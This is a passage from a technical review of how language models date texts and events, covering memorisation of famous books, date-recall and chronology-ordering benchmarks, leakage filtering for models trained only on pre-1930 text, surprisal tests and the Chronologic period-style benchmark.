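| GLM-4-9B | 5.4 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| TASPT | 89.1 | 90.3 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 92.3 |

The researchers blame the small share of historical text in the models' training data and a tendency to hallucinate about time. But ignorance alone can't explain the scores, because a random guess would pick the right English period 9% of the time and Llama did so only 0.03% of the time. GLM-4's precision on English was 41% and its recall was below 1%, as would happen if it rarely named a period from the list but was often right when it did. The scores probably reflect the format of the answers more than the models' knowledge.

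Qwen2 may have been good at identifying the period that the Chinese texts described, even though it rarely identified when they were written. It was exactly right for only 7% of passages but within one period for 58%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Like the *History of Ming* from the Qing period, the Later Jin, Yuan and Ming books mostly describe the preceding period on the list, and these four periods make up about half of the passages. If Qwen2 named the dynasty that a passage was about, it would often be off by exactly one period. A trained model such as TASPT can learn this offset from the labels. The prompt asked for the author's period but didn't say that this would differ from the period described. Five labelled examples might have helped here as well.

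### Recognising the book

Raihan and Zampieri's sample prompt for CLMET quotes the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, published in 1813, so the right answer is 1780–1850. Both a language model and a person who knows the novel can answer correctly without using its style as evidence.

Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, measured how much this matters. They first tested how well OpenAI's models had memorized each of 571 works of fiction from 1749 to 2020. They picked 100 passages from each book, each 40 to 60 tokens long and containing a single name, then hid the name and had the model fill it in. Nothing else in the passage gave the name away. One of the researchers who tried the task got none right, while GPT-4 got 98% for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 62% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

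Then they gave the models a random 250-word passage from each book and asked for the year of first publication. The table compares the tenth of the books that GPT-4 knew best with the tenth it knew least, by mean absolute error (MAE):

| Model | Best-known books | Least-known books |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3.3 years | 29.8 years |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 years | 14.5 years |

The two groups differ in other ways too. The best-known books include many nineteenth-century classics and much science fiction, and some kinds of book may be easier to date than others. But an average error of seven months is far too small to be explained by style. GPT-4 must have identified most of the best-known books and recalled their dates, as Chang and colleagues suggest. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) relies on such recall, asking models for the year of a work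 from its title and author alone.

The 14.5-year figure is more useful for anyone with an unknown text, and it isn't bad for 250 words of fiction. Each group has fewer than sixty books, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 21 years. The estimate could also be too optimistic, since a model that can't fill in a name may still know the book. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested GPT-4o on short excerpts from 20 well-known English novels. It filled in the hidden name correctly for 38.6% of excerpts, but when the name was visible, it correctly identified the title and author for 92.3%.

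Those excerpts averaged about 65 tokens, which is within the range that Raihan and Zampieri tested. Their corpora also contain the kind of text that models have often memorised. CLMET draws on Project Gutenberg and Colonia on a Brazilian public-domain library, and Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised old public-domain novels better than any other group of books. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the LLaMA 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters could fill in 8.5% of hidden names, while the one with 405 billion could fill in 33.1%. The gap between commercial and small open models in dating is therefore consistent with larger models having memorised more books, though they could also be better at dating.

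Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that their test texts may have been in the models' training data. It is not known how often this changed an answer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that most models have not memorised most books word for word, although Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. GPT-4o's 0.91 on DTE is some evidence of real dating skill, because people rarely quote texts such as old grain prices online. But the competition's dataset has been public since 2015, and it may have included the answers.

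### Ruling recognition out

A simple check for memorisation is to ask the model for each passage's title and author as well as its date, and to report separately the results for passages it recognises. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) uses questions about authorship to detect memorised novels. The check could exclude too many passages, since a model might name Dickens because the prose sounds like Dickens, which is a legitimate clue to the date. It could also miss passages from books whose century the model has memorised without the title or author.

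Obscure texts are a safer choice. For *Chronologic*, the researchers drew books at random from Harvard Library's scans, excluded well-known authors, and chose some other works deliberately, such as English books printed in Madras and Tokyo. They then hid 60 names in 16 of the books and asked four models to guess them. All 240 guesses were wrong. Because GPT-4o was much better at naming books than at filling in names, it would have been useful to ask for titles too.

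Paraphrasing a famous text doesn't hide it well. Srivastava and colleagues had a program translate their excerpts into six languages in which the novels had never appeared, including Yoruba and Tahitian, and GPT-4o still identified 69.4% of them. Shuffling the words of a passage lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by only a few points on most versions. Hiding the one character name lowered the average for the English originals from 63.8% to 33.6%, so a paraphrase would have to change the names as well. Paraphrasing is more useful for a comparison, because it replaces the old style with a modern one. If a model dates an obscure sermon correctly in the original but not in modern English, it was relying on the language. If it dates both correctly, the subject matter was enough.

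Unpublished archives offer the strongest protection against models recognising test passages. *Chronologic* argues that it is too late for a truly sealed test set, because the past is finite and models can train on whatever is public. Letters and account books that nobody has yet transcribed are an exception, because a model could not date them by recognising them. However, someone would have to type them up and keep them offline, and a merchant's letters can't show how well a model dates novels.

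### Newer models

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. *Chronologic* compares it with newer ones, though on writing in the style of a given year instead of dating. The project's date predictor, which has an error of 16.7 years on short passages, estimates a date for each answer. GPT-4o's answers came out 79 years too modern on average, those of GPT-5.6 about 7 years, and those of GPT-6 Astra 4 years. (Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages.)

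Judging a text's period may well be easier than imitating that period's writing. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to the authentic historical ones, the models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably date an unfamiliar passage better than GPT-4o did. It may also recognise more books, so a higher score on CLMET or Colonia would be even harder to interpret.

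## Asking large language models when an event happened

Without an archive to search, a large language model has to date an event from memory. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on BiTimeBERT, tested this memory in six models. They took events from 1750 to 2023 from Wikipedia and removed descriptions that contained a year, since the year would often give the answer away. Then they asked for the year, the month or the day, with 3,000 events for each unit. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Cohere's Command R+, AI21's Jamba, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The accuracies of GPT-4 and Llama were:

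| Model | Year | Month | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |

A random guess among 274 years would be right 0.4% of the time. BiTimeBERT had only 21 years to choose from and found the right one for 31.9% of the EventTime events. The two sets of events differ, though. Large language models also usually train on Wikipedia, where many of these events probably appear next to their dates, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models date events that Wikipedia leaves out.

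When Llama got a date wrong, it tended to give one that was too late. One possible reason is that far more text exists about recent decades than about the nineteenth century. Llama was also much worse than GPT-4 at recalling the month of an event. If it had recalled only the years and guessed the months, it would have scored 4.4% by month. Its actual score suggests that it recalled the month for about a third of the events whose year it recalled, compared with about three quarters for GPT-4.

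### Why some models score higher on days than on months

GPT-4's identical scores for months and days are suspicious because they suggest that it gave the correct day for every event whose month it got right. The results for the two models mentioned earlier, which scored higher on days than on months, are even stranger.

Chance can explain only a small part of this. With 3,000 events per test, the difference between two scores near 56% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The tests may also use different events, and those with a recorded day are probably better documented, which would make the day test easier in one respect.

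The scoring rule could matter too. According to the appendix, the scoring program reads a date without a day as the first of the month, so "June 1993" becomes 1 June 1993. This works if both the model and the answer key leave out the day. But suppose a model replies "12 June 1993" when asked for the month. If the program compares complete dates, it marks the reply wrong, although the month is right. A model that likes to give full dates would lose points in the month test but not in the day test. (The rule can also be too generous. In the day test, "May 1886" would count as correct for an event on 1 May 1886, but only about one event in thirty falls on the first of a month.)

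Whichever explanation is right, the gap between a model's month and day scores isn't a reliable measure of how precisely it knows dates.

### The same fact asked in two ways

Wallat and colleagues also tested whether models could link people and times in both directions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with a person's name, then gave it the person and asked for the time. The number of correct answers fell by between 47% and 68%, depending on the model.

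Reversing a question can make it harder, so a loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily show a serious inconsistency. A rough idea of when Reagan was in office is enough to say who was president of the United States in 1985, but not to say what year he took office. There are also fewer plausible presidents than plausible years. A person with consistent but imprecise knowledge would therefore lose some accuracy too.

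Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, made a closer comparison, because the two versions of each question have the same answer. For example, the historian Jaroslav Pelikan joined Concordia Seminary in January 1949. One version asks where he worked right before January 1949, and the other asks where he worked right before Concordia Seminary. The answer to both is Valparaiso University.

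Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given three examples, correctly answered 36.4% of the questions that named an employer or other neighbouring fact, but only 25.4% of those that gave the date. It answered both versions correctly in 19.2% of cases, or about half of those it got right with a neighbouring fact. That share rose to 72% when the examples resembled the question and spelled out the reasoning. Many lists of jobs and offices are in chronological order, so a model could learn which employer came before another without learning the dates well.

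The study's consistency score is the share of question pairs with two identical answers, so a model can score high by giving the same wrong answer twice. In the test with three ordinary examples, BLOOMZ, an older open model, scored higher than Gemini (38.8% against 33.8%) but got both answers right in only 0.2% of cases.

Models can also give a correct answer but attach a wrong date to it. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes models that correctly said a tradition was on UNESCO's heritage list, or named the right director, but gave a wrong date. A scoring program that checks only the main answer will miss these errors.

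### Facts that were true for a period

TimeStress, the dataset that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used to compare units of time, consists of facts that hold for years, such as a presidency or a marriage, rather than events with a single date. Samarkand, for example, belonged to the Soviet Union from 1922 to 1991, so a model should give the answer "Soviet Union" a lower probability for 1789 than for 1950.

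The best five of the 18 models won between 72% and 83% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. They clearly connect facts with roughly the right period. But very few facts passed the strict test described earlier, which allows no mistakes. The most robust model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, managed this for about 10% of facts when the times were years, and for 6% when months and days had to be right too. (The abstract in the published version gives 11% for the best model.)

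The strict score makes the models look worse than they are. Each fact comes with about 4 correct and 25 incorrect years, or roughly 90 comparisons. If a model got each comparison right 99% of the time, independently, it would still get every comparison right for only about 40% of facts. The comparisons aren't actually independent, because if the model gives the answer a low probability in one correct year, it can get many comparisons wrong at once. The test also measures probabilities rather than written answers, so a model could fail it and still name the right country for each year when asked.

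It is more informative to look at which wrong dates win. The researchers express the distance of a tested time from a fact's period as

|α| = (days between the middle of the tested time and the middle of the period) / (days in the period)

Times inside the period have an |α| below 0.5. For Barack Obama's eight-year presidency, 1998 has an |α| of about 1.8, and the beginning of 1989 has an |α| of 3.

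For facts on which a model won at least 95% of the comparisons, 28% of the wrong years that beat a correct one had an |α| of at least 1, and 9% had an |α| of at least 3. The tested dates extend to an |α| of 5, so if errors were equally likely at all wrong dates, those shares would be about 89% and 44%. The models' errors therefore cluster around the true period, as expected if their knowledge is imprecise. But imprecision can't explain the more distant errors, which are like placing Obama's presidency in the 1980s.

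The models failed to transfer knowledge from one unit of time to another in 38% of cases, so the researchers explained in the prompt that a year consists of months and a month consists of days. This reduced the failures to 32% when the models received plain text, but made no substantial difference when the questions and answers were formatted as a chat. The models surely contain information about how a calendar works, so the failures more likely come from how "2011" and "14 March 2011" affect their predictions.

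### Dating two events without being able to order them

A person who knows that the telephone dates from 1876 and powered flight from 1903 also knows which came first, but it is hard to test whether the same is true of language models. Wallat and colleagues had models order pairs of events that were 1, 10 or 100 years apart. Gemma, Qwen and Jamba each got exactly the same score for all three gaps. This could happen if a model always picked the event listed first and that event was the correct answer equally often in all three sets, or if someone copied the numbers into the wrong cells. Only GPT-4 and Command R+ have a different score for each gap, so the results are weak evidence on whether wider gaps make ordering easier.

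Even with reliable scores, a model could put two events in the wrong order because it has the wrong date for one of them. If GPT-4 gives the right year for 77% of events, it dates both events correctly in only about 59% of random pairs. For Llama, the figure is 28% of pairs. Separating ordering errors from dating errors requires testing a model only on events it has already dated correctly.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, did this for economists who want to test financial forecasts on past data. They often tell a model to use only information from before a certain date, which assumes that it can tell what came before. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the years of events from the twentieth century and kept 100 events that it had dated correctly, one for each year. Then they gave it shuffled lists of these events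 to put in order, twenty lists for each length. The last column below converts their average values of Kendall's tau (τ) into the share of pairs in the right order, which is (1 + τ)/2:

| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 93.5% |
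| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 83% |

Perfectly ordered lists become rarer as lists get longer mostly because longer lists contain more pairs to get wrong. A list of 5 events contains 10 pairs and a list of 20 contains 190, so the same 6% error rate means less than one wrong pair in the short list and about eleven in the long one. The perfect score on lists of two may also be luck, since a model that got 6% of pairs wrong would still get twenty in a row right 29% of the time. GPT-4.1 shows little sign of getting worse at comparing events as lists grow to about twenty events, but it is clearly worse with 100.

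Still, 6% is a lot for events whose years the model had just given correctly. Sorting the years GPT-4.1 gave would have put every list in perfect order. Spreading the events over two thousand years helped only a little. The model ordered 55% of five-event lists perfectly, but none of the lists with fifteen or more events.

Smaller models can fail even when comparing two events. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a date as known only if a model gave it correctly across several wordings and again in a separate question. The models then compared known events more than 50 years apart, with at most a few sentences of reasoning. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, made no mistakes on 17 pairs, and the older Qwen2.5 failed on 3 of 25. DeepHermes 3 failed on 9 of 19, about the rate expected from guessing, although it knew the individual dates about as reliably as the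 other two. These samples are small, and the researchers found that 28% of the failures across all their tests were problems of format or scoring.

Apparently, being able to state a date doesn't mean that a model will use it. If the question is "When was the telephone invented?", the date is the next thing to write. In an ordering question, the model has to recall two or more dates that nobody asked for and compare them before it starts its answer. It may instead rely on other associations, such as which event usually comes first in texts that mention both. (Whether it has something like an internal timeline is a matter for studies of its activations.)

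A training experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the idea that dating events and ordering them are partly separate skills. They trained Qwen2.5 with rewards for correct final answers to questions that combined two or four dates. The model's failure rate on four-date questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the individual dates hardly changed. When they instead fine-tuned it on written-out chains of reasoning, the failure rate rose to 77%.

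GPT-4.1 had similar difficulties with overlapping periods. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked it whether groups of US presidents had all been alive at the same time, that is, whether the youngest was born before any of the others died. In batches of six statements, the model recognised 87% of the pairs that did overlap, 80% of the groups of three and 62% of the groups of four. It was much better at judging whether a president could have used a particular invention in office, with at least 98% accuracy in batches of 6 and 20 statements. (The results for batches of 10 are identical to those for pairs of presidents in the other experiment, so one set is probably misplaced.) However, it accepted that Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president.

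### The effect of reasoning before answering

If a model struggles because it has to compare dates before it starts its answer, letting it write the dates down first should help. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested this with lists of 2 to 43 US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional mode for reasoning at length before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-5 has adjustable levels of reasoning effort.

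Claude put every list in the correct order with its reasoning mode on, and so did GPT-5 at medium and high effort. GPT-5 at low effort made one mistake, on a list of 25. Claude without reasoning and GPT-5 at minimal effort did about as badly as GPT-4.1, which ordered 36% of the lists of ten exactly right and none of the lists of thirty or more.

Some of GPT-4.1's failures had little to do with time. Given all 43 names, it put them in almost perfect order, but it nearly always added names that weren't on the list. The added names were always presidents, so they must have been Cleveland and Trump. GPT-4.1 was evidently reciting a memorised sequence. In one reasoning trace, Claude instead began by writing out the presidents with their terms and marking those who weren't on the list. Reasoning also helped Claude pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. It found exactly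 the right set in 98 of 100 attempts with reasoning and in 2 without.

Presidents are an unusually easy case for this method, because a model can list the whole series and cross out names. Yu and colleagues also found a large effect for unrelated events, which have no such series. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3 failed to rank four known events correctly in 13 of 14 cases, about as often as random ordering would. With the mode on, it failed on only 4% of ranking questions of all lengths, but it still failed about half the time on questions about which event came after a given one. Reasoning made the model slightly less reliable on individual dates, so better knowledge of the dates can't explain the improvement.

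Simply telling a model to think step by step has less predictable effects. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) stated each event's first and last year in the prompt, so models did not have to recall any dates. A typical question was whether the fourth cholera pandemic (1863–1875) came before the Second World War (1939–1945). GPT-4o answered 91% of the "before" questions and 96% of the "after" questions correctly. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini got 76% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

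GPT-4o averaged 87% across all thirteen possible relations between two periods, such as one containing the other. Adding an instruction to think step by step lowered its score to 65% but raised Phi-3-mini's from 56% to 75%. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 55% to 99% on calculations such as when an event that recurs every twelve years will happen again. The researchers cut off answers after 512 tokens, which may have removed some of GPT-4o's conclusions, but they don't say how often this happened.

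Islakoglu and Kalo also replaced the names of the events with "Event A" and "Event B". The prompt still gave the years, so the comparison was the same, but GPT-4o's average fell from 87% to 78%. They suspect that the models had relied partly on memorized information about the events. If so, a model may correctly answer a question about two famous wars without comparing the years in the prompt.

Reasoning cannot supply a date that the model never learned. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) gives the example of a customs allowance for the baggage of airline crews, which started at 100 dollars, rose to 300 and was later cut to 150. Without documents, all nine models in the study put the amounts in ascending order, presumably because allowances usually go up. When given the dated documents, eight of the nine gave the correct order. In another example, about four customs regulations, the search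 returned only some of the documents, and the model gave a plausible but wrong order.

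## Using date prediction to test models trained only on old text

A vintage language model can't have memorised anything from after its cutoff if its training documents are correctly dated. A 1937 almanac catalogued under 1907, or a modern preface in a scan of an old novel, is enough to cause temporal leakage. Researchers try to detect leakage before training by dating the documents, and after training by testing the model.

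### Keeping later text out

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a vintage model in April. It has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. (They chose that date because works from up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.)

To filter the documents, the researchers built a classifier that looks for anachronistic *n-grams*, or runs of consecutive words. An example would be "World War II", since the individual words existed in 1930 but hardly anyone had reason to put them together. The classifier judges whole documents, so it may miss a two-page introduction from 1975 in a 400-page novel from 1875, because the introduction contributes very few of the document's n-grams.

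Some later text got into talkie's training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but not the laws. The model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

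Such a filter is hard to perfect. Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents have the wrong date, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It removes 950 misdated documents and 9,990 correctly dated ones, and misses 50 misdated ones. A stricter setting would catch more of the later text but also remove more old text, which is already scarce.

Luo and colleagues relied on catalogue dates and rules for cleaning the text. Their 1913 model has 7.24 billion parameters, and nearly 98% of its training text comes from Harvard Library's scanned books. They deleted ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses, and lines that credit editors. These rules target modern additions to old documents, which a classifier for whole documents could miss, but they don't help much against a modern document with an old date.

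Some of those got through as well. One cause was that a periodical's catalogue date can refer to the whole series. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so the filter accepted a much later volume, from which the model probably learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. An early version had also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues trace this to the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789.

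*Wieszcz-XIX* describes a more elaborate filter, for Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The filter excludes any document that contains a copyright notice or an unmistakably later word, such as "gestapo". Less reliable signs count only in combination. If a document mentions two post-1918 years, the filter excludes it only if at least 80% of the relevant words have the modern spelling *-cja* instead of *-cya*. If it mentions three such years, the threshold is 20%.

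This caution is necessary because old texts also contain future years. A loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error in an encyclopedia changed 1289 to 1989. The name "Stalin" could not serve as a warning sign either, because it appears as a surname in the press of 1914.

Together, the checks removed 3,733 of 298,102 documents, including 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions that could not be identified as modern from the catalogue's date field. Some later text remained, including eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The filter missed these volumes because it relied on a library's label for the literary period of each work, which doesn't date the translation.

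Leakage can also happen after pretraining, when developers turn a model into a chatbot by training it on examples of good answers. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits, and an earlier version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted an answer only if all its numbers and all its words, apart from function words such as "the", came from a source passage that predated the cutoff.

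### How surprising a model finds later events

Another way to look for a model's cutoff is to measure how improbable it finds descriptions of events from each decade. The usual measure is *surprisal* in bits per byte, the score used earlier for the Harvard books:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / (number of bytes in the text)

P(text) is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a model gives a 50-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the surprisal is 60/50 = 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

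Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 short descriptions from *The New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and averaged it by decade. The average rises after the model's training cutoff, most strongly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

One would expect a rise if the training data stopped in 1930, but not necessarily one that is strongest twenty years later. The delay may be because many leading figures of the 1930s and 1940s, such as Hitler, Churchill and Roosevelt, were already in the newspapers by 1930, while the following decades brought space flight, hydrogen bombs and dozens of newly independent countries. The leaked documents about the New Deal and the war could also make events from those years less surprising. Retraining the model without those documents would show how much they matter.

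Surprisal depends on wording as well as knowledge. A model trained on no text from after 1918 should have no information about the Second World War or the "NKWD", the Polish name of the Soviet secret police of the 1930s. In the tests of the Polish models, the phrase for "Second World War" had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, while "NKWD" had a surprisal of 8.17.

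The levelling-off suggests that surprisal doesn't measure distance in time. Once most of the names and objects in a description are unfamiliar, an event from 2005 is hardly more surprising than one from 1965. The test therefore gives a rough idea of where the training data ends, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate how recent an event is. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the researchers can tell, talkie can't identify its own cutoff date.

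Levine and colleagues present the test as an early step towards measuring how well models can predict the future. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects that there is no proof that talkie can predict anything, and that the released model lacks the documentation needed to try. The surprisal test doesn't settle whether talkie can predict events, since a model can assign a higher probability to one true description than to another without being able to forecast either event.

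### Separating the cutoff from other causes

Descriptions of recent events might simply be harder to predict for any model. To check this, Luo and colleagues included a modern model in a similar test, with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They also tested TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on texts from London, and GPT-1900. The average surprisal, in bits per byte, was:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
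|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| 1913 model | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Llama's surprisal stays about level across the decades and falls slightly for recent ones, so the later descriptions don't seem to be harder to predict in general. (Its value after 2023 comes from only 38 events.) The control isn't perfect, because Llama probably trained on these Wikipedia pages. The vintage models' surprisal starts to rise shortly before the cutoff. This may be because people keep writing about an event for years, so most of the writing about events just before a cutoff comes too late to be in the training data.

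For a 100-byte description, talkie's increase of 0.467 bits per byte comes to about 47 bits, which makes the text about a hundred trillion times less probable. Some of this could come from the date, because Luo and colleagues scored each description together with a phrase containing the year. If talkie gave the correct year a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, that alone would add nearly 7 bits, about a seventh of the increase.

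As a tighter control, the Polish project put 14 later terms and 14 period terms into sentences in the same style and tested its own models and two modern ones on them. For the project's largest model, loss was 3.06 bits per byte higher on the later terms than on the period terms. For Bielik, a modern Polish model, it was 0.13 lower. The project's model showed just as large a gap for words such as *penicylina* and *helikopter*, which the filter had not used to exclude documents.

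Average surprisal can't reveal a handful of leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about individual events. The models had to give the year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, and Google's Gemini judged the answers. The chat version of talkie succeeded on 34.5% of events before its cutoff and on none of the 1,025 later ones, though it gave some correct detail for about nine of the later events. The 1913 model succeeded on 6.2% of events before its cutoff and on one later event.

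These results don't prove that the training data is clean. If the 1913 model can recall only 6% of the earlier events, it will seldom recall a later event that it could have learned about only from a misfiled volume.

A vintage model may give a date even for an event its training text doesn't cover. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest Polish model gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that had killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating it as a union of dynasties.

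### Using a predicted year to correct for anachronism

Surprisal shows how well a text fits all of a model's training data. To find out which year the text fits best, a model needs to learn about dates. Duderstadt and Helm, whose work inspired the talkie test, trained a model much like TempoBERT on American English from 1990 to 2019 (*A Model of the Language Process*, 2026). Choosing among 30 years, the model was right 70% of the time.

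When they gave it a year and asked it to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it answered "Obama" for every year. The existing model they had started from may have had a strong preference for that name. They corrected for this by asking how much each name changes the predicted year:

P(name | sentence, year) ∝ P(year | sentence with name) / P(year | sentence without name)

They applied the formula to the model's four most probable names, assigning each the same prior probability. The corrected predictions matched each president's time in office. The example shows that a model can contain information about dates that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers.

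### How Chronologic dates a passage

*Chronologic*, the test of period style from September 2026, has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts. One question asks for a statement about the fate of the soul that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. An answer can be recognizably modern without containing an obvious anachronism. For example, an 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, where a present-day model writes "primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960.

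The date predictor is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The researchers trained and tested it on 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. They put all of an author's texts in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the weakness of a random split.

It chooses among 36 ten-year classes from 1680 to 2040. Because the standard penalty ignores the order of the calendar, *Chronologic* spreads the target over neighbouring decades with a bell-shaped (*Gaussian*) curve:

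*t*ₖ ∝ exp(−(*m*ₖ − *y*)² / (2 × 15²))

Here *y* is the true year, *m*ₖ is the middle of decade *k*, and 15 is the spread in years. For a passage from 1883, the target is roughly:

| 1840s | 1850s | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s | 1900s | 1910s | 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 26% | 19% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

The training penalty is −Σ *t*ₖ log P(*k*). If the model predicts exactly these percentages, the penalty is about 1.8. If it still gives the 1880s 26%, but gives only 0.1% to each of the other eight decades and 73% to the 1990s, the penalty is about 5.5. The standard penalty would be 1.3 in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the 1880s.

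The classes start two decades before the earliest training passage and end two decades after the latest. Otherwise the curve for a text from 2025 would lose most of its right-hand side, and the model would learn to date such texts too early.

### What an error of 16.7 years means

The predictor's error of 16.7 years, mentioned earlier, is for single passages from 1831 to 1930. It is not a mean absolute error (MAE) but a *continuous ranked probability score*, which takes the whole predicted distribution into account:

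CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *F*\*(*x*))² d*x*

As in TicTac's training penalty, *F* is the running total of the predicted probabilities and *F*\* is the correct running total. If a model puts all its probability on one year, the score is the distance from the true date. If a model is uncertain, it gets a lower score by spreading its probability sensibly across years.

The predictor's score of 16.7 is the same as the average score of a forecast that gives every year from 1831 to 1930 equal probability, if the passages are spread evenly over that century. The predictor isn't given the century, however, and a forecast spread evenly from the 1700s to the 2020s would score about 31. A single prediction is therefore about as useful as being told the century. Many of the passages are only a sentence or two long, which probably explains much of the imprecision.

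### Comparing answers with genuine passages

Because single predictions are so uncertain, *Chronologic* compares each answer with genuine passages that the predictor has also dated. Suppose a model has to write like an author from 1880, and the predictor dates its answer to 1907, 27 years too late. The comparison uses genuine passages of similar length from 1870 to 1890. Say there are ten, with errors of −31, −18, −9, −2, 4, 8, 15, 22, 34 and 51 years. The answer's error is higher than eight of the ten, which puts it at the 80th percentile. That isn't unusual for one answer, since two genuine passages have higher errors.

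A pattern emerges only over many answers. If a model writes just like the period, its percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The researchers measure the average distance *W* by which the percentiles, in order, would have to move to be evenly spread. They also calculate *W*₀, the average distance for equally large samples of genuine passages, which is above zero by chance. The score for period style is

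score = 100 × [1 − max(0, *W* − *W*₀) / (0.5 − *W*₀)]

If all of a model's answers are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles, *W* is 0.25. With a *W*₀ of 0.02, the score is 52. If every answer looks more modern than all the genuine passages, the score is 0.

A second classifier, also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, estimates whether a person or a language model wrote each answer. The results were as follows, with positive errors for answers that look too modern:

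| Model | Period style (0–100) | Average error (years) | Human authorship (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | +84.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | +79.1 | 5.7 |
| talkie, base model | 54.4 | +30.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | +27.5 | 11.9 |
| talkie, chat version | 87.7 | +12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | +6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period texts | 98.9 | +2.9 | 88.4 |
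| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | +4.0 | 23.7 |

Training only on old text doesn't teach a model to tell 1850 from 1920. The chat version of talkie is far better at period style than GPT-4o but slightly worse than the newest general-purpose models. Its answers look too modern, probably because its training data contains more text from the end of the period.

A high score doesn't require much knowledge of the period, though. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 340 examples raised its style score from 65.8 to 98.9, but its score for filling gaps in historical texts fell from 65.6 to 38.9. GPT-6 Astra's answers look right for their date, but the second classifier usually identifies them as written by a model. The researchers found that recent models exaggerate, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making female characters too pious.

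The base version of talkie does better when it only has to recognise period writing. Another part of the benchmark compares the probabilities that models give to genuine and wrong answers. On gap-filling questions, talkie gave the genuine answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model with the same architecture trained on the modern web. Since the two models share a design, the difference most likely comes from their training texts.

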